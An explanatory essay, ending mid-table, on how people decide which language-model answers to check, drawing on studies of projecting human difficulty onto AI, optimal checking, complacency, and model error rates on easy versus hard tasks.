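# When users check AI answers by how hard the task seems

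## When is checking an AI's answers misallocated?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that produce text in answer to a prompt. People use them to look up facts, draft letters, write code and work through problems. Their answers are often right, but wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones, so users have to check to tell them apart. Checking, or verification, is any effort to find out whether an answer is right, such as rereading it carefully, redoing a sum, opening a textbook or asking a colleague. Checking everything would use up much of the time the model saved, so people choose which answers to check.

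One obvious way to choose which answers to check is by how hard the question seems. Suppose a physics teacher is writing a worksheet. She asks a model why muons that form high in the atmosphere reach the ground before they decay, which takes special relativity to explain, and she checks the answer line by line against a textbook. Then she asks how many of the thirty elements on her list are metals, and pastes the number into the worksheet without checking it. The worry is that people who work this way will miss errors in the answers that look simple.

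But nothing in the scene shows that she made a mistake. The model may almost never miscount, or a wrong count on a worksheet may hardly matter.

Human difficulty is how likely people are to fail a task, either as measured or as they estimate it. Perceived difficulty is how hard a particular user thinks the task is. Of the two, the teacher knows only the perceived difficulty when she decides whether to open the textbook.

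Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, define overreliance as users accepting incorrect recommendations from a model. They distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action that an observer can record, such as pasting in a whole answer without reviewing it. The teacher relied on the count whether or not she trusted it. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

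Overreliance and misallocated checking are different faults. Anyone with limited time will accept some wrong answers, even if they use that time as well as possible. A missed error (a wrong answer that a person judges to be correct) is therefore a case of overreliance, but it doesn't show that the person misallocated their checking.

### What "hard" can mean

A question can be hard for a person to solve or hard for the model to get right, and its answer can be hard for a person to check. People call all three "hard", and a user who decides which answers to check by how hard the question seems is assuming that a question that is hard in one of these ways is hard in the others.

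The tasks that people find hard need not be the ones that are hard for an AI. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) took a public set of images for which people had rated their own confidence, trained an image classifier on it, and compared the two on ten randomly drawn pictures. On two of the ten, the classifier had low confidence while people had medium to high confidence. People also differed among themselves on almost every picture, so the average over many people was a poor guide to what any one of them found hard. A comparison of ten pictures using an image classifier can only illustrate the possibility. How often current language models fail on questions that people find easy has to be measured.

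How hard a task is can also differ from how hard its answer is to check. Finding the two prime factors of a long number is laborious, but multiplying them back together takes a moment. Counting how many speakers in a long transcript supported a proposal takes no special skill, yet the only sure check is to read the transcript and count again. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, holds that whether a tool is worth using depends more on the cost of checking its output than on how often it errs. When the tool pulls set fields out of documents, checking costs far less than producing the output, so the tool can save money even if somebody reviews everything. In work that is mostly judgement, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, and the saving disappears.

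*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a rough figure for professional work as a whole, using published times from GDPval, an OpenAI test built on tasks from real occupations. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes to review a finished one, so review takes about 27% as long as doing the task. This average is a poor guide to any single answer.

The effort of checking an answer also depends on who is checking and what resources they have, so an answer that is easy to check in one place can be almost impossible to check in another. People usually judge an answer from their own knowledge, against a text they already have, or by searching elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues chose their tasks to cover all three. A teacher may see at once that a stated count is absurd, while a pupil would have to look up every element. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists unreliable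 connections, few local reference works, paywalls and the price of mobile data as obstacles to searching in poorer settings.

### When a check pays

Four quantities decide whether a check is worth making. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from a missed error, and c the cost of the check, with L and c in the same unit (minutes will do). The check pays when

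p × d × L > c.

p × d is the chance that the check finds an error. Multiplying it by L gives the average loss the check prevents, which has to outweigh the time and effort of checking. If any of the three factors is close to zero, the check is a waste of time. People readily see this for p and L, since there is no point in checking a source that is never wrong or a detail that nobody will use, but they more easily forget d. For example, a teacher who couldn't follow the relativity might read the muon answer for an hour with almost no chance of spotting a flaw.

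When a user doesn't have time for every worthwhile check, it makes sense to rank the checks by p × d × L / c, the loss averted per minute, and work down from the highest until time runs out. She misallocates checking when she departs from that ranking, spending minutes on answers where checking averts little loss per minute and leaving unchecked others where it would avert more. Checking some answers less than others, or not at all, follows from the ranking and isn't a mistake in itself.

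*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives nearly the same rule from a formal model of a chain of AI programs, each of which works from the previous one's output. Replacing a lighter check with a more thorough one is worthwhile as long as the extra cost is less than the product of three quantities: the loss from an error, the chance that there is an error to catch, and the additional share of errors that the thorough check detects. The model also separates errors in the input from errors that the next program makes itself. Checking the input does not catch the second kind, just as the teacher could verify the count and then mistype it.

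A user can glance at an answer for ten seconds or examine it for an hour. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance that an existing error remains unfound shrinks exponentially with time, so each minute is less likely to find it than the one before. In his main example, a checker needs 5 minutes on average to find an existing error. An error found now takes 10 minutes to repair, while one that is missed takes up 600 minutes later, so finding it saves 590 minutes. At the start of the search, the chance of finding an existing error is about one in five per minute. Any checking is therefore worthwhile only if p × 1/5 × 590 is greater than 1, which means the error rate p must be above about 0.85%.

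Above it, the best checking time grows only with the logarithm of the error rate. On Lijo's formula and the same costs, an answer with a 5% chance of being wrong should get about 9 minutes of checking and one with a 20% chance about 16, which is less than twice the time for four times the risk. A person who spends all her checking time on the riskiest-looking answers is therefore probably not following the best plan, even if she has judged the risks correctly.

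In the model, the best amount of checking leaves both groups of answers with the same rate of surviving errors, 0.85%. So if errors in two groups are equally quick to find and equally harmful, but more survive among the answers that look easy, the user has been stopping too early on those. Lijo's result depends on the exponential search curve, and he reports that it holds only approximately with other curves.

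All of this assumes that the user knows p, but she only has an estimate, and a bad estimate is enough to misallocate her checking. Lijo calculates what happens when a checker believes the model is ten times as reliable as it is. When errors are common enough that she still checks something, she appears to save about 12 minutes per task but actually loses about 33, after counting the time spent dealing with the errors she let through. He also had a language model review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it looked up figures in all 40 briefs and missed no wrong figures. When he told it 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the briefs, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the 40. This is one preprint by an independent researcher, and the reviewer had the costs written into its instructions, so the experiment is not evidence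 about people. But the stakes, the cost of a lookup and the reviewer's skill were the same both times, so the false error rate alone caused the missed errors.

Users can also misallocate effort by checking too much. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. If the user confirms only the end result, an early error can spoil everything after it. But confirming every step defeats the purpose of having an agent, and one participant in the preliminary interviews said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself". The researchers built a model that places checkpoints to minimize expected total time. In a trial with 48 people, those checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. However, the model accounts for errors only by the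 time needed to fix them, even when they lose money or embarrass someone.

### Complacency and optimal monitoring

People who study cockpits and control rooms encountered this problem long before language models. They call it complacency when an operator stops properly monitoring a machine that usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on the subject, finds that existing definitions mostly agree that complacency involves a person monitoring an automated system less often than is optimal or than some norm requires, and performance failing as a result.

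The difficult part is showing that someone checks "less often than is optimal". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way investigators used the term "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a safety consultancy's page on the concept, quotes a passage in which they write that to call behaviour complacent is to blame the operator for failing to detect signals, when the fault may lie in the design of the system. A missed signal doesn't prove complacency, because an operator who checks each of six gauges exactly as often as the best possible schedule requires will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when something fails. On this argument, an operator is complacent only if he monitors less than is optimal, so anyone who calls him complacent has to work out the optimum first.

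*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted that calculation for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and was then applied to previously reported data. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were growing complacent. The model's best schedule was also the same however reliable the automation was. The rule above would not predict this, because under that rule a lower error rate always makes a check less worthwhile. What counts as optimal depends a good deal on the penalties and the task in the model.

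*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. This finding is equally consistent with neglect and with an operator rationing attention that can't cover every task. Only a comparison with the optimal allocation of attention could distinguish the two.

### A worked example

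The same comparison applies to a user of a language model. In an example with invented numbers, the user has 100 equally important answers, of which 80 look easy and 20 look hard.

| | Answers that look easy | Answers that look hard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 80 | 20 |
| Chance that an answer is wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Expected errors in the group | 4 | 4 |
| Time for one check | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
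| Share of errors that a check finds | 90% | 30% |
| Time to check the whole group | 160 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Errors caught by doing so | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Errors caught per hour | 1.35 | 0.36 |

This user is right that the hard-looking answers are riskier; each is four times as likely to be wrong. But if she spends 200 minutes checking all twenty of them, she catches 1.2 errors on average and misses 6.8. If she instead checked the eighty easy ones first and used the remaining 40 minutes on four of the hard ones, she would catch 3.84 and miss 4.16. Her mistake is to rank answers by p alone, ignoring how long each check takes and how likely it is to catch an error if there is one.

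By the same rule, checking an easy answer is worthwhile only if the user would lose more than about 44 minutes to a missed error (2 divided by 0.05 × 0.9), and checking a hard one only if she would lose more than about 167. A user who would lose an hour should therefore check every easy answer and none of the hard ones, while one who would lose ten minutes should check nothing.

The ordering could change if errors in the hard answers do more damage. Suppose she were expert enough to find 90% of the errors in the hard answers too. At ten minutes a check, she would still catch slightly more errors per minute by checking the easy answers. But if a missed error in a hard answer did 1.25 times as much damage as one in an easy answer, a minute of checking would be worth the same in either group. If she found only the 30% in the table, it would have to do 3.75 times as much damage. Both differences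 are plausible, since people may well save their difficult questions for things that matter.

A lower error rate among the easy answers can also reverse the result. If everything else stays the same, a minute of checking catches equally many errors in either group when that rate is about 1.3%, and more in the hard group when it is lower. At 1%, for instance, an hour spent on the easy answers catches 0.27 errors and an hour on the hard ones catches 0.36. At that rate, the user who studied the hard answers and pasted in the easy ones unread spent her checking time on the right group.

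She could hardly tell from experience which case she is in. If the model gets 5% of easy questions wrong, twenty answers in a row will still all be right about one time in three. Lijo gives a rule of thumb for showing, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below some threshold. The number of answers one must check in a row, and find correct, is three divided by the threshold. For a threshold of 1.3%, she would have to check about 225 easy answers and find them all correct before she had good grounds to stop checking them.

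Whether the physics teacher is misallocating her checking depends on how often models get easy questions wrong, whether people in her position check those answers less, and how many of the errors they would find if they checked, as well as on her own behaviour.

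## Do people expect AI to find hard what people find hard?

The physics teacher can't look up how often the model miscounts, so she has to guess from what people can do. Almost anyone can count the metals on a list, so presumably the model can too. This guess relies on human projection, the assumption that whatever predicts success for people also predicts success for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, formalized this assumption and tested it with school mathematics and with a chatbot for parents.

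### How people judge a solver

The model is based on how people judge one another. It assumes that every solver has one level of ability, that every task has one level of difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Item response theory, the statistical method behind most standardized tests, makes the same assumptions.

The model also assumes that a hard success is better evidence of high ability than an easy one, and that an easy failure is better evidence of low ability than a hard one. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a strong pupil solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 90% and 20%. A teacher has one of the two in front of her and, to begin with, thinks either equally likely. If the pupil fails an easy problem, the chance that this is the strong one drops to 17%, because the weak pupil fails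 such problems five times as often. A failure on a hard problem lowers it only to 33%. Success on an easy problem tells her next to nothing (52%), and success on a hard one raises the chance to 75%. (The paper prints its formal condition on failures with the inequality the other way round, but its own prediction needs this direction.)

None of this is a mistake when the solver is a person. Projection enters when the judge has to decide how hard a task is for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that she assumes as

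assumed AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty,

where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. They derive the formula from a judge who takes human difficulty as her starting point and adjusts it with whatever impression she has of what the AI finds hard. The vaguer that impression, the closer λ is to 1. On this account, somebody who has never used a language model should project more than somebody who knows one well.

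One prediction is therefore that people will expect an AI to do worse on tasks that people find harder. Another is that they will draw stronger conclusions when it fails an easy task or succeeds at a hard one than when it fails a hard task or succeeds at an easy one.

### Expectations for easy and hard problems

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They had adults solve the problems online and measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage who got it wrong. Then they gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about one problem in five whether people found the problems easy or hard, so human difficulty did not predict its errors. This result covers one model on one test. In the same data, Google's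 Bard did worse on the problems that people found harder, and the data don't show whether the errors of later models follow human difficulty.

In the belief experiment, each participant tried to solve ten problems. For each problem, 222 participants estimated the percentage chance that a randomly chosen person had answered correctly, and 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had. They were paid a small amount for accuracy. Neither group heard about the other, and the instructions didn't mention difficulty.

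Both groups lowered their estimates as the problems got harder. For every ten additional people in a hundred who failed a problem, participants took 6.5 percentage points off their estimate for a person and 3.2 off their estimate for ChatGPT (slopes of −0.65 and −0.32). The approximate figures at the two ends of the scale were these:

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success of a person | 85% | 30% |
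| Actual success of people | 95% | 21% |
| Expected success of ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | 80% | 80% |

Participants expected ChatGPT to fail one in ten of the easiest problems and about one in three of the hardest, but it failed about one in five of both. Someone who used these estimates to decide which answers to check would mistakenly treat the hard answers as three and a half times as likely to be wrong as the easy ones.

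The slope for ChatGPT is only about half the slope for people, so participants didn't treat it as just another person. One natural explanation is that they projected human difficulty onto it only partially, with λ somewhere between 0 and 1. Another is that they thought ChatGPT was more able. They gave it an 80% chance of success on average, against 64% for a person, and in the ability model a very able solver loses less as the problems get harder. To separate the two explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux took the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people and compared their slope with the one for ChatGPT. The two were close, at −0.35 and −0.32. They conclude that the gap comes partly from a higher opinion of ChatGPT's ability, in which case people may project difficulty more fully than the halved slope suggests. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it rests on 245 predictions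 about people, and choosing participants for their high average estimates tends to select those who lowered their estimates least on hard problems.

An earlier experiment with trivia questions found a weaker link between difficulty and what people expect of an AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer sixteen sets of twelve questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, half the workers estimated their own score and another person's, and the other half estimated their own score and an AI's. A third of the workers never learned any real scores. In this group, workers who thought they had done badly on a set also gave the other person a lower estimate. Those assessing an AI gave it much the same score however they thought they had done themselves. On average, these workers placed the AI 3.0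 points above themselves and another person 0.8 points above.

A worker's guess at her own score reflects how hard the questions seem to her (and her opinion of herself), so this result counts against strong projection. The evidence is more evenly balanced for workers who did see real scores. Kelly and colleagues fitted several statistical models to these workers' estimates. In one, workers judge the other agent's ability separately from their own but assume that it finds the same questions hard. In another, they judge the agent without reference to themselves. The second model predicted the estimates about AI slightly better, with an average log-likelihood of −2.13 against −2.18 (higher is better, and random guessing would score −2.56). For estimates about people, the model with shared difficulty was better by a wider margin, −2.00 against −2.13.

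People may be less likely to project human difficulty onto AI when the questions are trivia. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected AI to beat humans at retrieving facts, and someone who thinks of AI as a vast store of facts has little reason to expect it to struggle with an obscure one. People may more readily assume that a hard school mathematics problem is hard for anybody. Two studies can't settle whether the kind of task explains the difference, but they suggest that people project difficulty more in some settings than in others.

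### What people conclude from a success or a failure

Users also revise their expectations as they see what a system gets right and wrong. In the second part of the belief experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a very hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem from either the easiest or the hardest tenth of problems, and then revised their estimate.

The revisions followed the ability model. The regression slopes that Dreyfuss and Raux report imply that success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, while failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Difficulty therefore affected how participants interpreted successes more than how they interpreted failures. Participants always revised an estimate about a hard problem, so the experiment doesn't show how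 far a brilliant answer about relativity would raise a user's confidence in the model's counting, which is the case that matters most for the worksheet.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) provides some evidence on that from a larger collection of such judgements. It studies how a person who has seen a model answer one question forms a belief about whether it will answer another correctly, which the paper calls the human generalization function. The researchers gathered 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI test sets, on subjects ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles. In each example, a participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then change the estimate.

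For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people did not change their estimate, since an answer about a television comedy is little evidence about arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore focused later rounds of the survey on pairs that were likely to change estimates. People generalize in fairly regular ways, so the team could train BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text of two questions whether a person would change their estimate. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranks them correctly about 81% of the time, against 60% for a method that uses only whether the first answer was right.

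BERT's predictions partly fit the ability model. On average, it gave a 46% chance that a person would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one pair of questions, a right answer to a basic question about colours hardly affects what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer does. Vafa and colleagues warn that this interpretation doesn't hold for every pair.

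They also give examples of such inferences going wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem about income and saving became more confident that the model would correctly add small whole numbers. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 solved the economics problem but got the sum wrong. This is nearly the same as the teacher's situation, but the researchers chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

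Projection can reduce people's trust in an AI system as well as inflate it. Dreyfuss and Raux showed this with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that responds to each parent's question with one of a set of answers written in advance and approved by people. When Dewey makes a mistake, it gives a sound answer to a different question. Participants here project their sense of which texts are alike, rather than their sense of difficulty. A parent who asks which car seat to buy and gets advice on where to install one can see how the misunderstanding arose. If the answer is about brands of baby food, she can't, and she concludes that the chatbot is hopeless.

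In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey and then two useless ones. About half saw understandable failures, and the rest saw baffling ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. Baffling failures reduced the parents' estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than understandable ones, and their stated trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw baffling failures chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% respectively had used Dewey, but that is only about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust. Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so some of those who turned away gave up a good source because its rare mistakes looked stupid.

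### Which tasks people hand over

Dreyfuss and Raux show with a theoretical argument that a manager who projects fully will tend to give an AI either everything or nothing. If the AI beats her staff on hard tasks but not on easy ones, and she tries it on the hard ones, she sees it do better than people. Because she thinks in terms of one level of ability, she concludes that it is more capable than her staff, expects it to do better on the easy tasks too, and hands those over as well. Using the AI only where it is better is never stable, because success on one kind of task always changes her mind about the other. Using it for nothing is always stable, because she then never sees evidence that could correct her.

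Even after she delegates the easy tasks, the results may not correct her mistake, because she looks for a single level of ability that best fits everything she sees. A large lead on the hard tasks can outweigh a small deficit on the easy ones.

Kelly and colleagues similarly found that workers expected an AI's scores in the four trivia topics to be much more closely linked than a person's. But the AI systems' scores varied between topics about as much as people's did, and workers kept their expectation even after seeing real scores over repeated rounds.

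Dreyfuss and Raux tested the all-or-nothing prediction with sixty mathematics problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. For each problem, participants chose a person or the AI to solve it, saw whether their pick had succeeded, and earned three cents if it had. At the end they chose, for a larger bonus, who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Choosing people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones would yield the most correct answers, 14.4 on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI solved all twenty and 10.1 if people did.

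Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how they presented the AI. Some participants saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers letter by letter. Others saw a "black box", which the instructions described without mentioning humans. The researchers expected the black box to weaken projection, and the final choices were consistent with this. Of the participants who saw Morgan, 34% gave the AI everything. With the black box, only 15% did, and the share making the best choice rose from 55% to 73%.

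These percentages come from groups of 59 and 58 people in the second of two samples. In the first sample, with about 150 people in each group, the black box also reduced over-adoption but did not make the best choice more common. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which problems people found harder, so the researchers labelled the problems by school level for the second sample. The reduction in over-adoption is better supported because it appeared in both samples.

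Projection may not explain all of the over-adoption. Over a few dozen rounds, 66% and 78% are hard to tell apart, so some participants may have given the AI the easy problems because they had been lucky with it. But luck alone wouldn't produce a gap between the two presentations. Participants started with lower expectations of the black box, which could produce one, but the gap remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those expectations. They found further evidence that the presentation affected projection itself. By the end, participants who thought highly of Morgan on easy problems still tended to think highly of it on hard ones, while for the black box the two opinions had become unrelated.

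Vafa and colleagues consider how the same decision affects a model's performance. Tests usually score a model on a fixed set of questions, but in practice people give it the questions they think it can answer. A better model can therefore do worse on the questions it gets. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second does at least as well on every question. But a user soon sees that the first is good only for arithmetic and uses it only for that. When she sees the second handle multivariable calculus, she trusts it with all of mathematics and gets wrong answers on single-variable calculus.

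To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight language models, using BERT's predictions in place of human beliefs. A model scores higher when these predicted beliefs are confident where it is right and doubtful where it is wrong, and the doubt counts for more when mistakes are more serious. GPT-4 came first with 0.569 when the two counted equally, which corresponds to a person who uses the model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. It also came first for a person who wants to be 90% sure. For a person who wants to be 99% sure, it came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a far smaller model, came first with 0.392.

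Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can inspire false confidence, so where mistakes are serious, the more capable model may do worse on the cases people choose for it. But the reversal is slight, rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on predicted beliefs, and appears only when mistakes are weighted very heavily. The scores themselves are at least as informative as the ranking of the models. In the 99% setting, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so a score just below 0.4 means that people would be roughly 60% confident that the model would answer such a question correctly. That holds for all eight models.

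### How far the evidence reaches

All three studies use data from 2024 or earlier, and only 24% of the people judging ChatGPT in the belief experiment had ever used an AI system. If λ shrinks as people learn which tasks are hard for a system, regular users of current models may project less. They have also seen AI succeed at far more hard tasks, which under the ability model should raise their confidence in it on other tasks.

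More recent work gives some reason to doubt that experience corrects beliefs about AI quickly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could delegate decisions about grammar, travel and images to an AI. They revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under the rules of probability. They delegated more when they believed more strongly that the AI would be right. People with greater AI literacy did not delegate reliably more or less than others, though literacy is different from long use of one system. These results concern beliefs about accuracy in general, so they don't show how much people today expect AI accuracy to fall as tasks get harder for humans.

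Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. A user who knows little about a system can sensibly start from how people would do. Learning about each kind of task separately would avoid the distortion, but it would take much longer. Projection does less harm the more closely the system's errors follow what people find hard.

The experiments also don't measure checking, only what people believe and what they delegate. In the sixty-round experiment, participants automatically learned after every problem whether the answer was right, but a ChatGPT user has to find that out herself. She can also take an answer and then check it, which neither the participants nor the imagined users in Vafa and colleagues' scoring could do. If she expects nine in ten easy answers to be right, she may well skip the check, but she may also check anyway because it takes ten seconds.

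## Do language models fail on tasks that people find easy?

If the physics teacher doesn't check her count of metals, she is relying on the model almost never getting an easy question wrong. At the worked example's invented costs, skipping the check made sense only if the error rate on easy questions was below about 1.3%. ChatGPT 3.5 failed about one in five easy school mathematics problems in 2023, which is far above that threshold.

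Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked whether models had become safer to rely on as they improved. In their opening example, early models failed at sums as small as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic and the errors did little harm. Later models could add numbers of fifty digits or more, so people may start to treat such a model as a calculator. But it fails when given "Add 3913 and 92", although it may answer "3913 + 92 =" correctly.

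### Difficulty on a human scale

The study covers 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some are "raw" models, which their developers trained only to continue text. The others were also trained to follow instructions, often using human feedback.

The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within some distance of another city, answer multiple-choice science questions, and transform texts, such as by extracting the domain from an email address. Each model got every question in 15 wordings. A program labeled the roughly 4.2 million responses correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, evasions and output that wasn't an answer.

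The researchers needed one scale of human difficulty to compare the five kinds of task. For each kind, they looked for a property that makes a question harder for people, such as the number of carries in a sum, the number of letters in an anagram or the obscurity of a city. (The science questions already came with human ratings.) In a first human study, they asked people how hard they found such questions, chose the properties that best matched the replies, and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 35 means that people expect about 35 in 100 people to fail. The scale therefore measures average perceived difficulty, which suits a study of users who decide by how hard a question seems.

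On this scale, unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and adding two numbers of about twenty digits scores 99. But the easiest of the three city questions that the paper prints as examples, which asks for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, scores 92. Most participants were not experts, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this raises the scores on some of the benchmarks. Most people would also get the Toronto question wrong, so a model's errors on even the easiest city questions are little evidence that it fails on tasks people find easy, and the sums and anagrams are a better test.

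### Concordance and correlation

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model succeeds on everything up to some level of human difficulty and fails only above it. A perfectly concordant model would let users draw a line and trust every answer below it. This is a different property from a correlation between difficulty and errors, as two invented models show:

| Share of people expected to fail | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
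|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct answers | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Model B, correct answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both models get 60% right overall. Model A's success rate falls at every step up in difficulty, so its rank correlation with difficulty is −1. Model B's correlation is weaker, about −0.87, because its success rate stays level and then drops once. Yet only model B has perfect concordance. Its users can skip checking answers up to the middle of the difficulty scale, whereas model A gets one in ten of the easiest answers wrong.

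Zhou and colleagues measure concordance by how closely a model's results follow a step, with success on every task below some difficulty and failure on every task above it. If success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve as difficulty rises, the measure equals the curve's steepest slope.

### What the older models got wrong

Models made more errors on tasks that people find harder. The correlation between errors and human difficulty was high for every model family and every kind of task, except for the BLOOM models on addition. People were therefore right to expect more errors on harder questions, and Zhou and colleagues recommend using human difficulty to predict success where nothing better is available.

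But the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The GPT models failed on some of the easiest anagrams and text transformations, and no LLaMA model got even 60% right at the lowest level. Only GPT-4 came close to being an exception, with almost perfect results on science questions from the easiest up to medium difficulty. Choosing a better wording for the prompt didn't produce an error-free range of difficulty either, and some wordings that worked well on hard questions led to more errors on easy ones.

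GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers had been aiming for high total scores, which a model can reach without getting all the easy questions right, and that training data had come to include more difficult examples. They didn't test either explanation.

The way models failed also changed. Raw models often avoided the question by producing text that nobody could mistake for an answer. In models with further training, plausible wrong answers replaced much of this avoidance, which had almost vanished by GPT-4. The LLaMA and BLOOM families include pairs of models with the same initial training, where only one model was then taught to follow instructions. The instructed models avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Training that penalizes hedging is a likely reason.

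This change leaves more of the checking to the user. She can see at a glance that gibberish is not an answer, but she has to check a wrong sum to know that it is wrong. In a second study, people often accepted wrong answers as correct. Avoidance might still have helped if it had been concentrated on the hard questions, but it mostly wasn't, so it didn't show users what level of difficulty was beyond the models.

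A much newer model shows a hint of the same habit. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave people and models Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. The clues for "advocaat", for example, describe a football coach, a drink and a profession. The better of the two people who tried all 200 puzzles failed 78 and left 47 of those blank. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 25 and left 7 of those blank, all 7 because it ran out of room while still working. However, the instructions asked for only a single word, which gave the model little encouragement to say that it didn't know.

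### Have easy errors become rare?

All 32 models are now outdated. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or reason at length before answering, and they say such systems may behave differently.

The researchers followed the paper with examples from four newer models. In one, OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when the letters spelled "yummy". The examples show that a reasoning model can still fail an easy question just after solving a hard one. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers picked them for being striking.

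That rate is hard to estimate because, when models make few errors, mistakes in the test itself matter more. If a model scores 95% on an old test, the other 5% may be questions with a wrong answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) ran several models on samples from fifteen old tests and checked by hand every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They removed the badly written questions and corrected the wrong keys. Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the apparent model errors on one set of simple word problems, and about half on GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school problems.

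The errors that remained were real, and for the better models they were few. These are the error rates on some of the cleaned tests, for models available in January 2025:

| | One- and two-step arithmetic problems (421) | School word problems (547) | What a pronoun refers to (195) | Questions about photographs (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high reasoning effort | 0% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
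| GPT-4o, November version | 0% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% | 2.2% | 13.8% | 11.7% |

In one of the pronoun questions, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Several models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Few adults would hesitate over this question, but Vendrow and colleagues judged the tests to be simple without measuring how people do on them.

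By the 1.3% threshold from the worked example, a user of o1 could have skipped checking school arithmetic but still had reason to check answers about what a pronoun referred to. A user of GPT-4o mini had reason to check everything except the simplest arithmetic. So the reply that errors on easy tasks are now rare was already partly true at the start of 2025, for strong models and familiar kinds of question.

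Models seem to be even more reliable at simple addition. In *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each added three numbers of up to three digits, twenty times, without a mistake. By Lijo's rule of thumb, 460 correct sums in a row support an average error rate below about 0.7%. On this evidence, a user who doesn't check a short sum is probably making good use of her time.

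### Are the remaining errors confined to pictures and trick questions?

The same experiment includes tasks on which the models did badly. Belotti and colleagues took eight tasks that economists use in experiments because they cost people effort, and showed them to the models as images. The average accuracy over all 23 models was:

| Task | Average accuracy |
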